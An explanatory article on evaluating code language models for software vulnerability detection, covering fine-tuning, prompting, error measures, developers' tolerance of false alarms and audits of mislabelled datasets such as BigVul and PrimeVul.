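# Can prompting or fine-tuning make code language models reliable enough for real-world vulnerability detection?

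## The task, the models and the measures

Software vulnerability detection is the search for flaws in a program that an attacker could exploit. People first did this by reading code, then built static analysers, which inspect code without running it, and dynamic analysers, which monitor a program as it runs. Ouchebara and Dupont (2025), in *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection*, date the first use of machine learning for the task to around 2007. Much current work relies on code language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of source code and text. They include small models such as CodeBERT, which has 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside the network), and general models such as GPT and Claude. Published results vary widely on how well these models detect vulnerabilities, and Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability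 Detection with Code Language Models*, traced much of the variation to faulty data and unsuitable scores.

### Vulnerabilities and their records

MITRE's *CWE Glossary* distinguishes weaknesses from vulnerabilities, two terms that people often use interchangeably. A weakness is a condition in software that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw that results from a weakness and that someone can exploit, harming the software's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

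MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of the types of mistake that programmers and designers make. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 of October 2026 contains 956 weaknesses. A separate catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), numbers individual flaws in particular products. Each vulnerability has one record, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE* page.

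Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160), a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, shows how the two are related. A client could send a short "heartbeat" message that overstated its length, and the server would reply with whatever lay next to the message in memory. OpenSSL (2014) attributed this to a missing bounds check, which exposed up to 64 kilobytes of memory to the other side of the connection. The fix added the check, and Langley (2014) carried it over to BoringSSL, Google's version of the library, in *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*.

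The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) assigns a CWE number to each CVE record that it adds detail to, but more than one number can fit the same vulnerability. INCIBE's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), the entry kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, files Heartbleed under CWE-125, out-of-bounds read, while MITRE's *CWE-130* lists it as a chain of weaknesses that starts with an inconsistent length field. Anyone who grades a model on naming the right category has to allow for this.

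### A function and its patch

The standard illustration of a missing length check, in MITRE's *CWE-120*, is a C function that copies a caller's string into a 24-byte buffer without asking how long the string is. Here is a variant of it:

```c
int greet(const char *src, size_t len)
{
    char name[24];
    memcpy(name, src, len);
    name[len] = '\0';
    return send_greeting(name);
}
```

The call to `memcpy` copies `len` bytes from `src` into the array `name`, and the next line adds the zero byte that ends a string in C. The array has room for 24 bytes. If `len` is 200, the copy runs 176 bytes past the end and overwrites whatever the program keeps there. That may include the return address, which determines where execution continues after the function finishes. MITRE's *CWE-787*, the entry for out-of-bounds writes in general, gives the consequences as crashes, corrupted data and, in some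 cases, code of the attacker's choosing. The patch is one line:

```c
int greet(const char *src, size_t len)
{
    char name[24];
    if (len >= sizeof(name)) return -1;
    memcpy(name, src, len);
    name[len] = '\0';
    return send_greeting(name);
}
```

The two versions share nearly all their text. A third version with `>` in place of `>=` would look even more like the patched one but still be wrong, because a 24-byte name would put the final zero one byte out of bounds.

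The code of `greet` alone is also not enough to tell whether the first version is vulnerable. If every caller already rejects names longer than 23 bytes, no attacker can reach the overflow, and by MITRE's definitions the function has a weakness but no vulnerability. Ding and colleagues raise the same problem for this whole line of research, because whether a function is vulnerable generally depends on other parts of the system, which may, for example, have already checked the input.

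Most studies nevertheless define the task as classifying a single function. Ouchebara and Dupont write it as a mapping from an input function X to a label y, which is 1 if the function is vulnerable and 0 if it is not. They regard this as a first step, since a developer also wants to know the type of vulnerability.

### Fine-tuning

Pretraining exposes a model to a large amount of code but does not train it specifically to detect vulnerabilities. Fine-tuning continues the training on functions labelled as vulnerable or not, which changes the model's weights.

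One way to do this is to add a classification layer, called a head. The network converts the function into a list of numbers, and the head turns that list into a single probability p that the function is vulnerable. In the usual arrangement, as Ding and colleagues describe it, the head starts from random values, and training then adjusts the head and the rest of the model together. The penalty for each example is typically −log p if the function is vulnerable and −log(1 − p) if it is safe. For the unpatched `greet`, an output of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the total penalty. Because vulnerable functions are rare, some researchers multiply the penalty on them so that a model that misses them cannot achieve a low total.

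The other way leaves the model as a text generator and trains it on written answers. The input is the function, the target is the word "Vulnerable" or "Safe", and training raises the probability of the right word. The target can also be longer, such as an explanation followed by a verdict. Ouchebara and Dupont test both forms on the same model. A head returns a number that a user can compare with a strict or lenient threshold, which is possible with a one-word answer only if the user can also see its probability.

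Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), where r is much smaller than d and k, so that an input x produces

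h = W₀x + BAx.

With d = k = 4,096 and r = 8, the full matrix has about 16.8 million entries and the two thin ones have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file that stores the adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, one can add BA to W₀, so the adapted model runs no slower than the original. A later variant, QLoRA, also compresses the frozen weights (from 32 bits each to 4 in Ouchebara and Dupont's case), with some loss of accuracy.

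### Prompting

Prompting changes the model's input without changing its weights. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives an instruction and the function to classify, with no examples. Ouchebara and Dupont's instruction begins "Classify the source code into Vulnerable or Safe" and ends with an empty slot for the label.

Few-shot prompting places solved examples before the question. Ding and colleagues tell the model that it is a security expert, show it one safe and one vulnerable function, and allow it to answer only YES or NO. Ouchebara and Dupont use six examples and compare several ways of choosing them. The simplest is to draw three vulnerable and three safe functions at random. Another takes the three vulnerable examples from the same CWE category as the function under test. This is possible in an experiment, where the category is already known, but a developer scanning new code does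 not know in advance which weakness to look for.

Retrieved examples avoid the problem. A second model, CodeBERT, converts every training function into a list of numbers, and a search returns the six functions whose lists are closest to that of the function under test. For `greet`, these might be other short functions that copy a string into a fixed array. Because the search compares whole functions, it would probably return much the same examples for the patched and unpatched versions. *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) presents retrieval as a lightweight alternative for people who lack the resources to fine-tune. Ouchebara and Dupont combine the two approaches in test-time fine-tuning, where they retrieve the six most similar functions and briefly train the model on them before it answers, instead of adding them to the prompt.

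Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Good reasoning about the unpatched `greet` would be that the array holds 24 bytes, `len` comes from the caller, and no line compares the two, so the copy can overflow. For the patched version, the model should find the comparison and conclude that the copy cannot overflow.

### Counting errors

Whatever the method, each verdict falls into one of four categories. A true positive (TP) is a vulnerable function the model flags, and a false negative (FN) is one it misses. A false positive (FP) is a safe function the model flags, and a true negative (TN) is one it labels safe.

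Suppose a model examines 1,000 functions, of which 20 are vulnerable. It flags 12 of those 20 and 28 of the 980 safe ones. Then TP = 12, FN = 8, FP = 28 and TN = 952.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of functions that are vulnerable | (TP + FN) / all | 20 / 1,000 = 2% |
| Flag rate: share of functions that the model flags | (TP + FP) / all | 40 / 1,000 = 4% |
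| Accuracy: share of verdicts that are right | (TP + TN) / all | 964 / 1,000 = 96.4% |
| Recall: share of vulnerable functions found | TP / (TP + FN) | 12 / 20 = 60% |
| Precision: share of warnings that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 12 / 40 = 30% |
| False discovery rate: share of warnings that are wrong | FP / (TP + FP) | 28 / 40 = 70% |
| False positive rate: share of safe functions flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 28 / 980 = 2.9% |
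| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.40 |

The accuracy of 96.4% is lower than the 98% a program would score here by answering "not vulnerable" every time and finding nothing. Such a program would score zero on F1 because it has no recall. But F1 combines missed flaws and false alarms into one number, which Ding and colleagues consider a poor guide to usefulness.

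The false positive rate, the share of safe functions that a model flags, is easily confused with the false discovery rate, the share of its warnings that are wrong. In the example, the same 28 mistakes give a false positive rate of 2.9% and a false discovery rate of 70%. The gap between the two depends on the base rate. With the same recall and false positive rate, the model would raise about 300 correct warnings and 14 wrong ones on a set of 500 vulnerable and 500 safe functions, and its precision would rise from 30% to 95%. A test set with equal numbers of each class can therefore make a detector look far more precise than it would be on ordinary code.

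### Pairs and the Vulnerability Detection Score

None of these measures shows whether a model responds to the flaw itself or to features that vulnerable functions merely tend to have, such as length or heavy use of `memcpy`. To test for this, Ding and colleagues built pairs into their 2024 dataset, PrimeVul. A pair consists of a vulnerable function and the same function after the commit (the recorded code change) that fixed it, and they kept only pairs whose two versions share at least 80% of their text. The two verdicts on a pair have four possible combinations, here with invented figures for 100 pairs:

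| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Fixed version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-correct (P-C) | flagged | cleared | 30 |
| Both-flagged (P-V) | flagged | flagged | 40 |
| Both-cleared (P-B) | cleared | cleared | 20 |
| Reversed (P-R) | cleared | flagged | 10 |

The pair-correct rate is 30%, but tossing a fair coin for every function would put about 25 pairs in each row. The net score accounts for such guessing by subtracting the reversed rate from the pair-correct rate, which gives 30% − 10% = 20%. The coin would score zero on average, and a model that always gives both versions the same verdict would score exactly zero. The net score also equals recall minus the false positive rate on the paired functions. The model flags 70 of the 100 vulnerable versions and 50 of the 100 fixed ones, and the 40 pairs with both versions flagged count in both figures and cancel out.

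Ding and colleagues' other measure, the Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S), starts from the false alarms. It fixes the highest false positive rate that users would tolerate, 0.5% in their experiments, and then reports the share of vulnerable functions that the detector misses:

VD-S = FN / (TP + FN), with the threshold set so that FP / (FP + TN) ≤ 0.5%.

In a test set of 1,000 safe and 20 vulnerable functions, the limit allows five false alarms. The evaluator lowers the threshold on the model's probability until lowering it further would flag a sixth safe function. If 6 of the 20 vulnerable functions are above that threshold, the model misses 14 and its VD-S is 70%. A lower score is better. The calculation needs a probability for each function, so it suits models with a classification head better than models that reply with a single word.

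A 0.5% limit on the false positive rate still permits 250 false alarms in a project with 50,000 safe functions. Whether a team would tolerate those depends on how many real vulnerabilities the model flags along with them, and Ding and colleagues leave the limit adjustable because different settings tolerate different rates. A definition of "reliable enough" therefore needs to specify the recall, the false discovery rate and the base rate of vulnerable code at which acting on a one-word verdict about a function would be worth a developer's time.

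## How reliable a detector must be for developers to use it

Most of the evidence on what developers will tolerate comes from static analysers, which produced warnings about code long before language models could. This evidence applies fairly well to AI detectors, because developers have to read the code and decide whether a warning is right, whichever kind of tool produced it.

### How many false alarms developers accept

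Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, interviewed 20 developers: 16 professionals at one large company and four graduate students with industry experience. All 20 thought static analysis was worthwhile, but 14 complained about the output, including false positives and long lists of warnings. Nineteen said that tools often failed to explain what the problem was, why it mattered or what to do instead. Some thought they could tolerate the false positives if the tools presented them better. The interviews did not establish how many false positives developers would tolerate.

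Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey and got 375 responses. Of those who responded, 90% would accept a "false positive rate" of up to 5%, 47% would accept up to 15%, and 24% would accept up to 20%. The graph's axis is labelled "Percent of results that can be false positives", so these rates are false discovery rates, meaning the share of warnings that are false. Christakis and Bird advise tool designers to go no higher than 15–20%, which roughly a quarter to a half of the respondents would accept.

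The makers of Coverity, a commercial static analyser, reached a similar number from their experience selling it. Christakis and Bird note that Coverity's developers aim for less than 20% false positives from their stable checkers, and usually choose to reduce false alarms over finding more bugs. In their experience, when more than about 30% of the reports are wrong, customers ignore the tool and also start to dismiss correct reports that they do not understand.

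*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) defines an "effective false positive" as a warning after which the developer takes no positive action, whether or not the warning is correct. A correct warning counts as one if the developer misunderstands it, but a wrong warning that prompts a useful clean-up does not. In code review, where colleagues read a change before it enters the codebase, Google allows up to 10% of warnings to be effective false positives. Sadowski and colleagues say in a footnote that the first author chose this number "somewhat arbitrarily", but that it seems to suit developers and matches the cutoff at other companies.

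Google enforces the limit with two buttons next to each warning, "Please fix" and "Not useful", and disables an analyser whose ratio of "Not useful" clicks goes above 10%. In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times a day. The ratio excludes warnings that nobody clicked, so it may make the analysers look better than they are. Clicks also depend on how a warning is worded. One correct check, for a function that accepted fewer formatting codes than programmers expected, drew a complaint about once a week until the team explained the restriction in the message.

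Developers also do not fix every real problem that a tool reports. During one week in 2009, Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from the Java analyser FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings and fixed 16%.

Academic papers often use "false positive rate" to mean the share of safe cases that a tool wrongly flags. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static security analysers, found 43 papers that report precision and only nine that report a false positive rate in this strict sense. Someone who applied Christakis and Bird's 15% threshold to safe functions rather than to warnings would accept 7,500 false alarms in a project with 50,000 safe functions.

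It is less clear how many missed flaws developers would accept in return for fewer false alarms. According to *CauSec* (2026), several tool designers assume that developers want fewer false positives even if the tool then misses vulnerabilities. The Microsoft survey supports this only in part. Respondents ranked false positives as far more annoying than missed issues, but when they had to choose, 49.3% preferred fewer false alarms and 50.7% preferred finding more real issues. One likely reason for the gap is that developers see every false alarm but rarely hear about a miss. The question also covered all kinds of bugs, and a missed vulnerability can do much more harm than a missed style error. A practitioner quoted in the title of *False negative* (Ami, Moran and colleagues, 2023) said of missed flaws that "that one is going to kill you".

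### AI detectors in developers' hands

Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap*, observed 17 professional developers at Microsoft using an AI detector on their own projects. The tool, DeepVulGuard, runs inside the code editor and works in two stages. First, a version of CodeBERT flags suspicious code, marks its location and names one of 27 vulnerability types. The researchers fine-tuned this model on more than 1.3 million alerts from CodeQL, a static analyser. Second, GPT-4 checks whether the flagged code is really vulnerable, and the developer sees only the alerts it confirms.

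Before the trial, the tool reached 80% precision and 32% recall on Python examples from SVEN, a hand-labelled dataset. Steenhoek and colleagues considered this good enough, citing a survey by Christakis and Bird as evidence that most developers tolerate a 20% false positive rate. The survey does not support that claim, since only 24% of its respondents would accept a rate that high.

Precision was far below 80%. The developers scanned 24 projects with over 1.7 million lines of code and got 170 alerts. Excluding four people who used the tool without the GPT-4 filter, the developers commented directly on 51 alerts and found 18% of them, about nine, useful. Another 51% were not useful because the tool lacked context. For example, it treated a web address from an internal database as one an attacker could control, or missed a check in the calling code. In the remaining 31%, the tool misread a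 pattern, such as by taking a harmless constant for a password.

Steenhoek and colleagues attribute the drop partly to programming language, because most participants wrote TypeScript or C#, which made up only 6% of the training data. Each SVEN example also fit inside one function, while the real projects had callers and a runtime environment. The high share of vulnerable functions in SVEN, half according to Ding and colleagues, probably contributed too, because it inflates precision.

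The 18% differs slightly from the share of alerts that were true, because one developer agreed that an alert about a key file described a vulnerability but dismissed it on the grounds that an attacker who could read that file could already read all the others. Recall is unknown because nobody knew how many vulnerabilities the projects contained. CodeBERT and GPT-4 are now old, and a detector built on current models could do much better. The developers' reactions are likely to stay relevant longer. On average, they rated the alerts 2.5 out of 5 for usefulness, and 53% said they trusted them. Frequent false positives had made 30% lose trust in the tool, by their own account, but 59% would have kept using it.

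DeepVulGuard's users found most of the alerts they discussed useless, even though it raised only about one per 10,000 lines. If the average function is 20 lines long, the projects held about 85,000 functions. Even if every alert had been wrong, the false positive rate could not have exceeded 0.2%, which is well within Ding and colleagues' 0.5% limit.

False positives are also a common complaint in more recent studies. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026), a literature review, found them described as a recurring problem in over two-thirds of the papers it covered. Kholoosi, Le and Babar (2025), in *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 60 security practitioners in 27 countries between March and May 2025. They recruited participants through a freelancing platform, so staff at large or heavily regulated companies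 may be missing. Of the 51 who had used AI tools for vulnerability work, 69% were satisfied. Their most common complaint, with 31 mentions, was about false positives, hallucinations and overstated risks, ahead of missing context (23) and missed threats (21). One respondent had spent five hours on an alert that turned out to be a non-issue.

The satisfaction figure covers every kind of AI tool and every stage of the work, including writing patches and reports. It also comes mostly from people who check the output, since 80% treated it as a recommendation that a person must review, while 6% used the tools to make decisions with minimal oversight. Checking is harder when the output comes without reasons, and *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026), a systematic review, lists AI flags without a clear justification as one thing that weakens practitioners' confidence.

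### What the base rate does to a detector

The figures from Microsoft, Coverity and Google are all shares of warnings, while Ding and colleagues' 0.5% limit is a share of safe functions. With b for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false positive rate, the conversion is

precision = R·b / (R·b + F·(1 − b)).

PrimeVul's test set has 695 vulnerable and 25,216 benign functions, so 2.7% are vulnerable. When Ding and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT and limited its false positive rate to 0.5%, it missed 88.78% of the vulnerable functions. It therefore found about 78 of them and wrongly flagged about 126 benign ones, which means about 62% of its warnings were false. Only a quarter of Christakis and Bird's respondents would accept a rate of about a third of that.

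Detecting vulnerabilities is probably much harder in ordinary code than in PrimeVul. Ding and colleagues took PrimeVul's benign functions from the same commits as the vulnerable ones, so the ratio between them doesn't show how often programmers write vulnerabilities. Suppose a project has 100,000 functions and 100 of them are vulnerable, though nobody knows the true number for any real project of that size. The same detector would find about 11 of the 100 and raise about 500 false alarms.

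| Code and detector, at a 0.5% false positive rate | Vulnerabilities found | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul test set, CodeBERT | 78 of 695 | 126 | 38% |
| PrimeVul test set, imaginary detector with full recall | 695 of 695 | 126 | 85% |
| Project with 100,000 functions, CodeBERT | 11 of 100 | 500 | 2% |
| Project with 100,000 functions, imaginary detector with full recall | 100 of 100 | 500 | 17% |

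In the large project, then, five out of six warnings would be false even if the detector found every vulnerability. To reach a false discovery rate of 20%, that detector could raise at most 25 false alarms among the 99,900 safe functions, a false positive rate of 0.025%. CodeBERT, with only 11 correct warnings, could raise about three.

Ding and colleagues chose the 0.5% limit themselves and did not derive it from a survey of developers. It is useful for comparing detectors on one test set. But a detector could have a perfect VD-S of 0% and still produce mostly false alarms in a large project, so a good score under this limit does not show that developers would use the detector.

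### Editors, code review and audits

How much reliability a team needs also depends on who reads the warnings and what they interrupt.

Alerts in an editor can interrupt programmers while they are working on something else. Christakis and Bird's respondents wanted results in seconds or minutes, and many suggested two analysers, a fast one in the editor and a slow one that runs overnight. One respondent asked for the fast one to have no false positives. In Steenhoek and colleagues' trial, 12 of the 17 developers wanted scans to run in the background while they edited, so a false alert could annoy the same person many times. Low recall does less harm here. A detector that caught one vulnerability in ten, and whose alerts were almost never wrong, would inconvenience a programmer very little, as long as nobody assumed that code without alerts was safe.

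Developers are more forgiving during code review, because the author has stopped writing and expects criticism. Google's first attempt to use FindBugs, in 2006, put the results on a dashboard that few engineers visited. Google had more success showing warnings in code review. At Facebook, according to the trade publication TechBeacon, developers fixed over 70% of the reported issues once an analyser ran on each change and showed its results in the review.

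Warnings that block a change must be more reliable than warnings a developer can ignore, because every false alarm stops work until someone overrides it. Google allows no effective false positives in the checks that run when code compiles, since those checks break the build. Sadowski and colleagues report that the teams who ask for analysers to block changes commonly have narrow, custom checks with no false positives. A general vulnerability detector would have to meet the same standard to block changes. It would also need high recall, because a detector that misses 89% of the vulnerabilities gives a team no reason to review its code less carefully.

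Expert auditors can work with far lower precision because they have set time aside to look for vulnerabilities, and a false alarm takes up only the time needed to rule it out. At Google, specialised teams already review the results of some security and privacy analyses before deciding whether there is a problem, and other developers never have to see them. Auditors can also start with the warnings in which the model is most confident. Many of Steenhoek and colleagues' participants used the confidence scores this way.

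Whether an audit is worthwhile depends on how long each warning takes to check. At an assumed 15 minutes each, an auditor would spend about 128 hours checking CodeBERT's 511 warnings in the project of 100,000 functions and would find 11 vulnerabilities, or one every 11 to 12 hours. That might be worthwhile for a web browser or an operating system, though 89 vulnerabilities would remain. At the five hours that Kholoosi and colleagues' respondent lost on a single alert, the false alarms alone would take 2,500 hours. If the auditor sent all 511 warnings to the project unchecked, its maintainers would have to check them, as already happens in open-source projects that receive unchecked AI reports.

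## Audits of the datasets

CodeBERT's 89% miss rate on PrimeVul is only as trustworthy as PrimeVul's labels. If a dataset labels a harmless function as vulnerable, a model's correct answer is counted as a miss, and models trained on the dataset learn from a wrong example. Several research teams have checked the labels of the most widely used datasets by hand and found many errors in most of them.

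### How a fixing commit becomes a label

Labelling hundreds of thousands of functions by hand would cost too much, so most large datasets take their labels from commits that fixed known vulnerabilities. Ding and colleagues describe the usual method, which was used to build BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul. Dataset builders collect fixing commits from sources such as the NVD and public bug trackers, and label the old version of every function that a commit changed as vulnerable. They label the new versions, and the functions that the commit left unchanged, as safe.

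This works for `greet`, where the patch changes one function and that function contains the flaw. Real commits often change other functions too. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from the compression library Zstandard. The commit that fixed CVE-2019-11922 changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four as vulnerable. Only one of them, `ZSTD_buildCTable`, wrote to the output buffer without checking that there was room. In the other three, the commit only added debugging messages.

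Labels can also be wrong because a dataset used the wrong commit. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, found that 47% of the wrong labels in their BigVul sample came from commits that had not fixed the vulnerability in question. Many of these were in Chromium, which supplies 36% of BigVul's vulnerable functions. Another 28% of the wrong labels were on functions that developers had only adjusted to fit the fix, for example by changing a parameter. The remaining 25% were on functions with unrelated edits, such as style changes.

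### How many labels are wrong

Croft and colleagues audited four datasets with different sources of labels. BigVul relies on published vulnerability reports. Devign uses GitHub commits that matched security keywords and were then filtered by hand. D2A uses warnings from a static analyser that disappear after a bug fix, and Juliet consists of artificial programs with deliberate flaws. Two of the researchers independently read 70 randomly chosen examples from each dataset, along with the commit or warning behind the label, and judged whether the code was relevant to the reported flaw. They found that 20% of the vulnerable labels in Devign were wrong, 46% in BigVul and 71% in D2A, but none in Juliet. They counted ambiguous labels as correct, so the true error rates could be higher.

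Ding and colleagues checked 50 functions labeled vulnerable in each dataset. Three of the researchers, including a senior security expert, read each function before and after the commit, the CVE record and any developer discussion. If anyone was unsure, the expert led a discussion before the three voted. A function counted as vulnerable if at least two of them agreed that it was. They used this procedure on CodeXGLUE (a repackaged Devign), on VulnPatchPairs, which draws on CodeXGLUE, and on their own PrimeVul. They also checked SVEN, but without the three-way vote.

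They took their figures for BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul from the 2023 paper in which Yizheng Chen and colleagues introduced DiverseVul. That paper used the same criteria but no majority vote. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), by Risse and colleagues, relabelled 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets. The table gives the share of vulnerable labels that each team judged correct. The results for Risse and colleagues are as Zhang and Chen report them.

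| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | DiverseVul paper | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 54% | 25% | – | 39% |
| Devign / CodeXGLUE | 80% | – | 24% | 47% |
| D2A | 29% | – | – | – |
| CrossVul | – | 48% | – | – |
| CVEfixes | – | 52% | – | – |
| DiverseVul | – | 60% | – | 65% |
| VulnPatchPairs | – | – | 36% | – |
| SVEN | – | – | 94% | – |

The teams disagree most about Devign. Ding and colleagues attribute this largely to their stricter definition, under which a function is vulnerable only if it is a security risk by itself. Croft and colleagues also counted as vulnerable any function that merely calls a vulnerable one or takes part in a flaw spread over several functions.

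The definition probably explains less of the gap than Ding and colleagues suggest. In their Devign sample, 18% of the functions were part of flaws spanning several functions, while 58% had nothing to do with security. Counting the 18% as correct would raise Devign's accuracy from 24% to 42%, still about half of what Croft and colleagues found. The two teams must also have read similar commits differently. For example, one commit in Devign mentions removing "ad-hoc leak checking code", which could be mistaken for a security fix.

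It is therefore hard to give a single error rate for any of these datasets. But even the audit that found the lowest error rate in BigVul judged nearly half of its vulnerable labels wrong. The hand-labelled SVEN is far more accurate, but it has only 803 vulnerable functions from nine CWE categories.

### Copies and random splits

Researchers normally train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on another. If a test function also appears in the training part, the model can answer from memory. Ding and colleagues searched the training data for copies of vulnerable test functions that were identical except for formatting. The share of these test functions with copies was 18.9% in CVEfixes, 12.7% in BigVul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in CodeXGLUE. DiverseVul's builders had removed duplicates by comparing the raw text, so copies with different spacing remained.

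Croft and colleagues also counted near-copies, meaning functions with the same label that differ by a few statements. By that standard, 10% of Devign, 17% of BigVul, 84% of Juliet and 98% of D2A are duplicates. D2A's figure is high because the dataset repeats a function each time the analyser flags another line in it. These percentages cover copies anywhere in a dataset, so they are not directly comparable with Ding and colleagues' figures, which cover only copies between the training and test parts.

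Zhang and Chen combined BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul and found that 10.5% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable also appeared with a safe label. Most of these conflicting labels came from different datasets, so the problem mainly affects people who merge datasets for more training data.

Assigning functions to training and test sets at random also causes a problem that Ding and colleagues call "time travel", in which a model can train on code from 2020 and then be tested on a function from 2015. The fixed version of a function may be in the training set while its older, vulnerable version is in the test set. Developers also tend to fix the same mistake in several places at once. Suppose one commit adds a length check to `greet` and to nine similar functions. If a random split puts eight of them in the training set and two in the test set, the model would find those two easy. It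 wouldn't have this advantage when scanning new code, because the fix doesn't exist yet.

The passage of time alone may matter less. Croft and colleagues sorted three datasets by date, trained a CodeBERT-based detector on the oldest 40% of each, and tested it on five progressively newer slices. Its performance did not fall significantly as the test data got newer. This suggests that random splits inflate scores mainly by putting closely related functions in both the training and test sets, rather than because vulnerabilities change much over the years. However, the experiment did not include a random split for comparison.

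### How PrimeVul tries to avoid these problems

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul by merging BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul. They left out Devign because so many of its commits were unrelated to security.

They began by removing copies. For each function that a commit changed, they deleted all spaces, tabs and line breaks and computed an MD5 hash, a short fingerprint of the remaining text. If the hash was the same before and after the commit, only the formatting had changed, and they discarded the function. They then kept one function for each hash in the merged data. This removed every exact copy between the training and test sets, but it could miss near-copies. For example, renaming the array in `greet` from `name` to `buffer` would give the function a new hash.

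They then replaced the usual labelling method with two stricter rules and kept the functions that met either one:

- **OneFunc** labels a function vulnerable if it is the only function that a security-related commit changed.
- **NVDCheck** labels a function vulnerable if the NVD's description of the CVE names it. It also accepts a function if the description names its file and the commit changed no other function in that file.

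OneFunc would skip the Zstandard commit, which changed four functions. Ding and colleagues applied their audit to 50 functions from each rule and judged 86% of the OneFunc labels and 92% of the NVDCheck labels correct. With 50 functions, a measured accuracy of 92% is compatible with a true value from about 81% to 97%, so the audit is too small to show that NVDCheck is more accurate than OneFunc or less accurate than SVEN.

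PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions from 755 projects, covering 140 CWE categories. The benign functions are the fixed versions of the vulnerable functions and the unchanged functions from the same commits.

Finally, Ding and colleagues sorted the functions by commit date. The oldest 80% became the training set, the next 10% the validation set (for tuning), and the newest 10% the test set. They kept all functions from one commit in the same set, so similar fixes made in one commit can't be split between training and test.

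### Why some studies use 564 test pairs and others 435

The original PrimeVul paper tests models on 564 pairs, but most later studies use about 435. According to DLVulDet's *PrimeVul* (2024), the dataset's GitHub page, the difference comes from version 0.1, released in September 2024. This version adds details such as CVE descriptions, commit messages and copies of the surrounding source files. The older datasets did not always record enough information to retrieve these details, so version 0.1 includes only the vulnerabilities for which the builders could retrieve them. This reduced the number of vulnerable functions from 6,968 to 6,004. *ObliVul* (2026) gives the number of pairs in the smaller release.

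| Part | Vulnerable functions, original | Benign functions, original | Pairs, original | Pairs, version 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,574 | 178,853 | 4,354 | 3,789 |
| Validation | 699 | 24,731 | 562 | 480 |
| Test | 695 | 25,216 | 564 | 435 |

Individual studies often lose a few more pairs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) could link 433 of them through their commits, *ObliVul* kept 422 after preprocessing, and *VulInstruct* (2025) used 419. These losses are unlikely to change a result much. But the drop from 564 to 435 removed 23% of the pairs, and the missing ones may not be typical because they come from poorly documented vulnerabilities. Small differences between scores on the original test and version 0.1 therefore mean little.

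The test pairs also come disproportionately from a few projects. *SBVUL* (2026) retrieved the source code for 414 of them and found that TensorFlow, the Linux kernel and the text editor Vim accounted for 43% of those. A model that does well on these three projects could score higher than it would on a wider range of software. To limit this effect, *SBVUL* used a sample of 200 pairs with at most ten from any one project.

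### Errors that remain in PrimeVul

Zhang and Chen audited far more labels than anyone before them. They had an AI agent based on Claude Opus 5 try to trigger the flaw in each of the 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, DiverseVul and version 0.1 of PrimeVul. The audit cost about $60,000.

For each function, the agent rebuilt the software as it was just before the fix. Where that was not feasible, it rebuilt the function with the code it needed to run. The agent studied the patch, wrote an input meant to trigger the flaw, and ran it on the old and fixed versions while dynamic analysers monitored the runs. In the Zstandard case, the old version wrote one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer, while the fixed version returned an error.

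The agent confirmed a label if it found a real defect that the labelled function had caused. It rejected a label only if it failed to trigger a flaw, showed that the test had run the disputed code and that the tools could have detected the flaw, and explained from the source why the function was not at fault. If it could do neither, the label stayed undecided.

| Dataset | Confirmed | Rejected | Undecided | Not tested successfully |
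|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 92.2% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| DiverseVul | 55.7% | 10.6% | 32.3% | 1.3% |
| BigVul | 40.5% | 43.4% | 13.6% | 2.6% |

PrimeVul's labels are clearly much better than those of its source datasets, but 92% is probably somewhat too high. Zhang and Chen reviewed 100 of the agent's PrimeVul confirmations without seeing its decisions and found the evidence convincing in 91. If that share holds for the other confirmations, about 84% of PrimeVul's vulnerable labels have solid evidence behind them. Some of the undecided labels will also be correct.

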